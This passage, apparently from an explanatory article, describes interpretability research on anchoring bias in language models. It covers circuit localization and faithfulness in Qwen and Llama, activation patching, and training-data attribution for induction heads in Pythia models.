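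This experiment can't show what in pretraining produced the effect. One possible cause is imitation of people, since arbitrary numbers can shift people's estimates, as Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune did. But *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found that the human effect shrinks or disappears when the anchor is random, so imitation should produce a weaker effect with a slot-machine number than with a non-random anchor. A base model may also learn from more than human writing, because some developers add example requests and answers, or text written by other models, to the pretraining data.

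### Following the number through the model

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman then used a method called circuit localization to look for the parts of the models that carry the anchor's influence. The method treats a model as a network of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, which process the information at each token. A circuit is a small set of connections between these components that accounts for most of a given behaviour.

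The first step is to express the behaviour as one number. The researchers used

m = score of the correct option − score of the option that matches the anchor,

where the scores are the model's logits. A smaller m means that the anchor has become a stronger competitor to the right answer. They ran each model on the prompt with the Xs and the prompt with the number, then estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference in m.

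They checked the resulting circuits by mixing the two runs. The connections in the circuit kept their values from the prompt with the Xs, and everything else in the model took its values from the prompt with the number. If the circuit really carries the anchor's influence, protecting it should bring m back to its normal level. The measure of success is

faithfulness = (m with the circuit protected − m with nothing protected) / (m with everything protected − m with nothing protected).

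Suppose m is 3 with the Xs and 1 with the number. If protecting the circuit brings m to 2.8, the circuit's faithfulness is 1.8/2, or 0.9, which means it accounts for 90% of the effect. In base Qwen, the top 5% of connections accounted for 92% of the effect of low anchors and almost all of the effect of high ones. Random sets of the same size accounted for none of either effect.

The models mostly used the same connections for low and high anchors. Within each model, the top 5% of connections for low anchors and the top 5% for high anchors overlapped by about two thirds, compared with about 5% for two random sets. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, a circuit found with one kind of anchor recovered 93% to 98% of the effect of the other. The models therefore don't seem to have separate mechanisms for raising and lowering estimates. A shared pathway that makes a recently mentioned number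 a more likely answer would produce both effects.

Base and tuned versions shared nearly as many of their top connections, 64% to 66%. But the circuits didn't always work when the researchers moved them from one version to the other. For low anchors in base Qwen, faithfulness fell from 0.92 to 0.29 when they replaced the model's own 5% circuit with the one from the tuned version. In tuned Llama, it fell from 0.41 to 0.17 when they used the base version's circuit. The researchers concluded that tuning keeps the broad pathway but changes which connections matter most.

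That conclusion holds best for low anchors and small circuits. For high anchors, base Llama did slightly better with the tuned version's circuit than with its own. Small circuits also sometimes failed within a single model. In tuned Qwen, the circuit for low anchors recovered only 46% of the effect of high anchors. With larger circuits, most of these differences disappeared.

The measure m is also an imperfect proxy for anchoring. Across questions, its correlation with the shift in the model's answer ranged from 0.75 for high anchors in base Llama to 0.18 for high anchors in tuned Llama. In that last case, the circuit may explain why the model shifted toward the anchor's option relative to the correct one, but not much about its final estimate.

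### Early or late layers

Huang and colleagues had earlier described anchoring as shallow, meaning that it happens in a model's early layers. They used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This method runs the model on a normal prompt and a corrupted one, then restores the internal values for one token at one layer and measures how much of the original answer returns. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" affected the answer only through their values before the middle layers. The researchers inferred that anchoring takes hold while the model is combining tokens into basic meanings, and that later reasoning can dilute it.

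The test used only ten questions, all chosen because the model had already shown anchoring on them. The result partly agrees with the circuits in Llama, where the important connections are mostly in the earlier layers and drop off sharply after the middle. In Qwen, these connections are in the middle and later layers, so anchoring in early layers may be a feature of Llama and not of language models in general.

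"Shallow" may also mislead. Once attention has copied the anchor's influence to later tokens, restoring the values at the anchor's own position will have little effect, even though the influence can still reach the answer through those tokens. The patching results show when the anchor's position stops mattering, which could be well before the model's estimate is fixed.

### From a pathway to its origin

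The same circuit could result from imitating people who anchor, from learning that nearby numbers in a document tend to be similar, or from learning to copy repeated text, so finding the circuit doesn't show how the model acquired it. Huang and colleagues say cognitive biases are inherited from training corpora, but they only examined a finished model, so their experiments could not have shown this. Comparing base and tuned versions of a model narrows down the stage of training, but linking the circuit to particular training text requires a different method.

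Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, developed such a method and tested it on induction heads. These are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If the token A was followed by B earlier in the text, they make B more likely when A appears again. For each training sample z, the method estimates how much a component's performance would change if z counted slightly more in training:

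influence of z = −(gradient of the loss on z) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the component's performance).

A gradient shows how a quantity changes as the weights change, and H describes how the effect of one change in the weights depends on other changes. The calculation covers only the component's weights.

The estimates alone could not prove causation, so Chen and colleagues retrained four small models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 160 million weights. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the development of induction heads, while repeating those samples sped it up. Removing or repeating random samples made almost no difference.

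Many of the most influential samples were text such as XML and LaTeX markup, computer code, database rows and meaningless strings that repeated the same few letters. If induction heads help carry an anchor into an answer, part of the bias would come from learning to copy repetitive files. People wrote some of those files, but the files contain no anchored judgments. The role of induction heads in anchoring is still a conjecture. The circuits for anchoring consist mostly of connections between attention heads, but nobody has shown that these include induction heads.

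The retraining also suggests that a bias may be hard to remove by filtering the training data. The models trained without the most influential samples eventually developed induction heads about as strong as those in the other models. Even when the researchers blocked learning from a random 95% of samples, the heads still began to form. Models can evidently learn the same skill from much of the text, and the influential samples mainly affect how soon they learn it. If anchoring depends on such a general skill, deleting the passages in which people anchor would hardly change the bias.

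Researchers could apply the same method to the anchoring circuit in a model with public training data, such as OLMo. Chen and colleagues have already ranked training samples for OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, though retraining models of that size was too expensive for them. Someone would then have to read the highest-ranked samples for the anchoring circuit to see whether they contain haggling and guesswork or mostly tables and code.
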